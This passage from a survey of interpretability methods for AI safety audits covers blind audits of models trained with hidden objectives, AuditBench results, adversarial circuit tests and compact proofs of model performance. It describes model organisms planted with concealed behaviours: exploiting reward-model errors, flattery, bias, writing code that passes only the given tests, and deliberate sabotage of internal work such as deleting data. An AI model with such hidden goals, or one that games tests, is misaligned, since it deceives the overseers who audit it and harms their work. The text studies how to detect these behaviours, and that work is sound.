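One researcher on the first team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One feature fired on text about errors in reward models, and its training examples included the invented documents. The remaining errors were then easy to find by searching the data or asking the model. One feature led to a nearly complete list of behaviours, although nobody had traced a circuit from the model's beliefs to its answers. The features' role was unclear. When the researchers later strengthened features for some of the errors, the corresponding behaviour became less likely, and they couldn't explain why.

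It's also doubtful that the first team needed an autoencoder. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary text search, which needed no access to the audited model. One of the invented documents was the 20th result, whereas the researcher had gone through almost 200 features. But the autoencoder worked in some cases where text search failed. For example, it revealed relevant features when the model processed only the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help audits in principle, but that they would need more blind tests to know whether it does in practice.

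The audit was probably easier than a real one because the training data stated the model's secret explicitly. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a copy of the model so that others can test their tools on it.

Interpretability looks less useful in a larger comparison. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests. An AI agent talked to each model, used one additional tool and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

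With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by generating varied texts for the model to complete, without examining the model's internals. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped on some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, these tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points. Autoencoders made little difference on average.

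Autoencoders made a large difference in one case. The agent identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without them and in 8 of 16 with them, because features about regulation led it to ask the right questions. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two of the best prompting tools.

Relevant features didn't always lead to the right explanation. One model cheated at programming by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agents also wasted time on false evidence, because a tool meant to make models more honest led the models to admit to faults they didn't have. The agents' success rate with that tool was only 22.3 percent. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri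 and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

Both studies provide direct evidence about finding planted problems but almost none about confirming that a model is safe, because every model in them had a problem to find. Neither measured how often an auditor would clear a harmful model or flag a harmless one.

### Inputs on which a circuit fails

A circuit can match the model well on average and still fail on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such failures in three published circuits. For each circuit, they measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's on all one million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts.

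| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The average IOI result was almost as bad as the worst Greater-Than result. Even in the ten worst Greater-Than cases, the circuit and the model had the same top answer. Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hypothesize that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. For Docstring, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which pushed the circuit towards the variable name "file".

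The test was harsher than earlier ones. In the original IOI comparison, a prompt and its corrupted version differed only in the names, while here they could also differ in the object and the place. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the wrong context entering through the ablated connections. But the dataset contained only eight objects, and others could cause worse failures.

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. If a circuit fails on a share $q$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ random inputs reveal no failure is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, a tester needs about 3,000 inputs if it affects one input in 1,000, and about three million if it affects one in a million. These numbers hold only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. This would matter for three models that Anthropic deliberately trained to sabotage work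 during the company's internal use, for example by deleting data. They generally behave normally elsewhere.

### Guarantees from an incomplete explanation

Researchers can try to prove that a model performs well across all inputs instead of testing a sample. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 tiny transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP block. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and it copies what it attends to.

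The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the explanation to handle many inputs at once. The proof assumes that any part of the model the explanation doesn't cover takes the most damaging value possible. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
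| Separate the model's three paths and ignore the order of the numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use the rest of the explanation as well | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Same, without the fact that some parts hardly vary | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

Proofs that relied on more of the explanation were shorter, but they guaranteed less because the explanation simplifies the model. At a fixed length, better understanding gave a stronger guarantee. In the last two rows, for example, one more fact about the mechanism doubled the guaranteed accuracy. Guarantees were also stronger for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

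For partial circuits, compact proofs have an important advantage over faithfulness scores, because a missing part weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. They also avoid the problem of matching resolutions, because they don't need a reference circuit. Researchers could compare an explanation in terms of heads with one in terms of features by the guarantees they support and the length of the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, and notes a trade-off between the two.

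The guarantee is still only for average accuracy, so a guaranteed 95.3 percent allows errors on almost 800,000 of the possible inputs. It is also unclear what a proof of safety would have to establish, because nobody has an exact definition of "harmless" like the one for "the largest of four numbers".

Small errors can also make a guarantee worthless in a deeper model. Let $e_l$ be the error that the explanation introduces at layer $l$, and $K_l$ the largest factor by which that layer can magnify earlier errors. The total error $\varepsilon_l$ then satisfies

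$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l.$$

If every layer adds an error of 0.1 and can double the error from earlier layers, the bound on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. The real errors may mostly cancel, but nobody can assume this in a proof without explaining why they do. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer. When they simplified three of its weight matrices separately, the combined bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

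*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the approach to dictionary features. It uses a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for many layers, and derives the recursive bound above. So far this gives a useful guarantee only for a single MLP layer, not for a whole model. The main obstacle within those layers is that several features affect the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30 percent of the features' total input to a typical neuron. A training penalty raised this share to 80 percent but also increased reconstruction error by about 20 percent.

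With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63 percent of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10 percent without a penalty. This makes proofs easier to build, but a list of features without their interactions still leaves too much unexplained. The same paper reports one encouraging result from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, where a more detailed explanation of small networks gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

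### How much understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to explain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an ambitious approach, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding, from a pragmatic one, which aims for safety interventions that work on test tasks.

The case for seeking a nearly complete explanation of a model is strongest when the goal is assurance. An auditor who understands only part of a model cannot rule out a harmful mechanism in the rest, and work on compact proofs shows how quickly unexplained parts weaken a guarantee. But the direct evidence comes from one-layer models on one simple task. Expecting a nearly complete explanation of a large language model to give a useful guarantee is an extrapolation, and the results with crosscoders show how far away such an explanation is.

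Google DeepMind's "A pragmatic vision for interpretability" (2025) instead judges methods by how useful they are on tasks. By that standard, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 could be more valuable than an almost complete one. SHIFT is direct evidence that a partial account can be used to fix a real fault, though in a small classifier. The standard also exposes weak results, as when a text search did as well as the autoencoder in the blind audit. Its limitation is that test tasks have known answers, so success at finding planted objectives may not carry over to objectives that arise on their own and leave no explicit trace in the training data.

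Neel Nanda has argued that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several, so it doesn't have to be reliable on its own. The value of such a layer depends on which problems it misses. Suppose ordinary tests miss 20 percent of harmful models, and an audit with interpretability tools misses half. If the failures are independent, only 10 percent of harmful models pass both. If the audit misses every model that the tests miss, 20 percent still pass. In that case the audit catches nothing new and may create false confidence, which Barez and colleagues list among the risks of partial understanding.

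AuditBench offers mixed evidence on this point. Two of the tools that use activations beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours, so they caught things that simple questioning missed. But none of the activation-based tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found that behaviour in most runs once it had a better prompting tool. To estimate what interpretability adds as a layer, researchers would need to count the models that only interpretability catches, and include harmless models to see how often it raises a false alarm.
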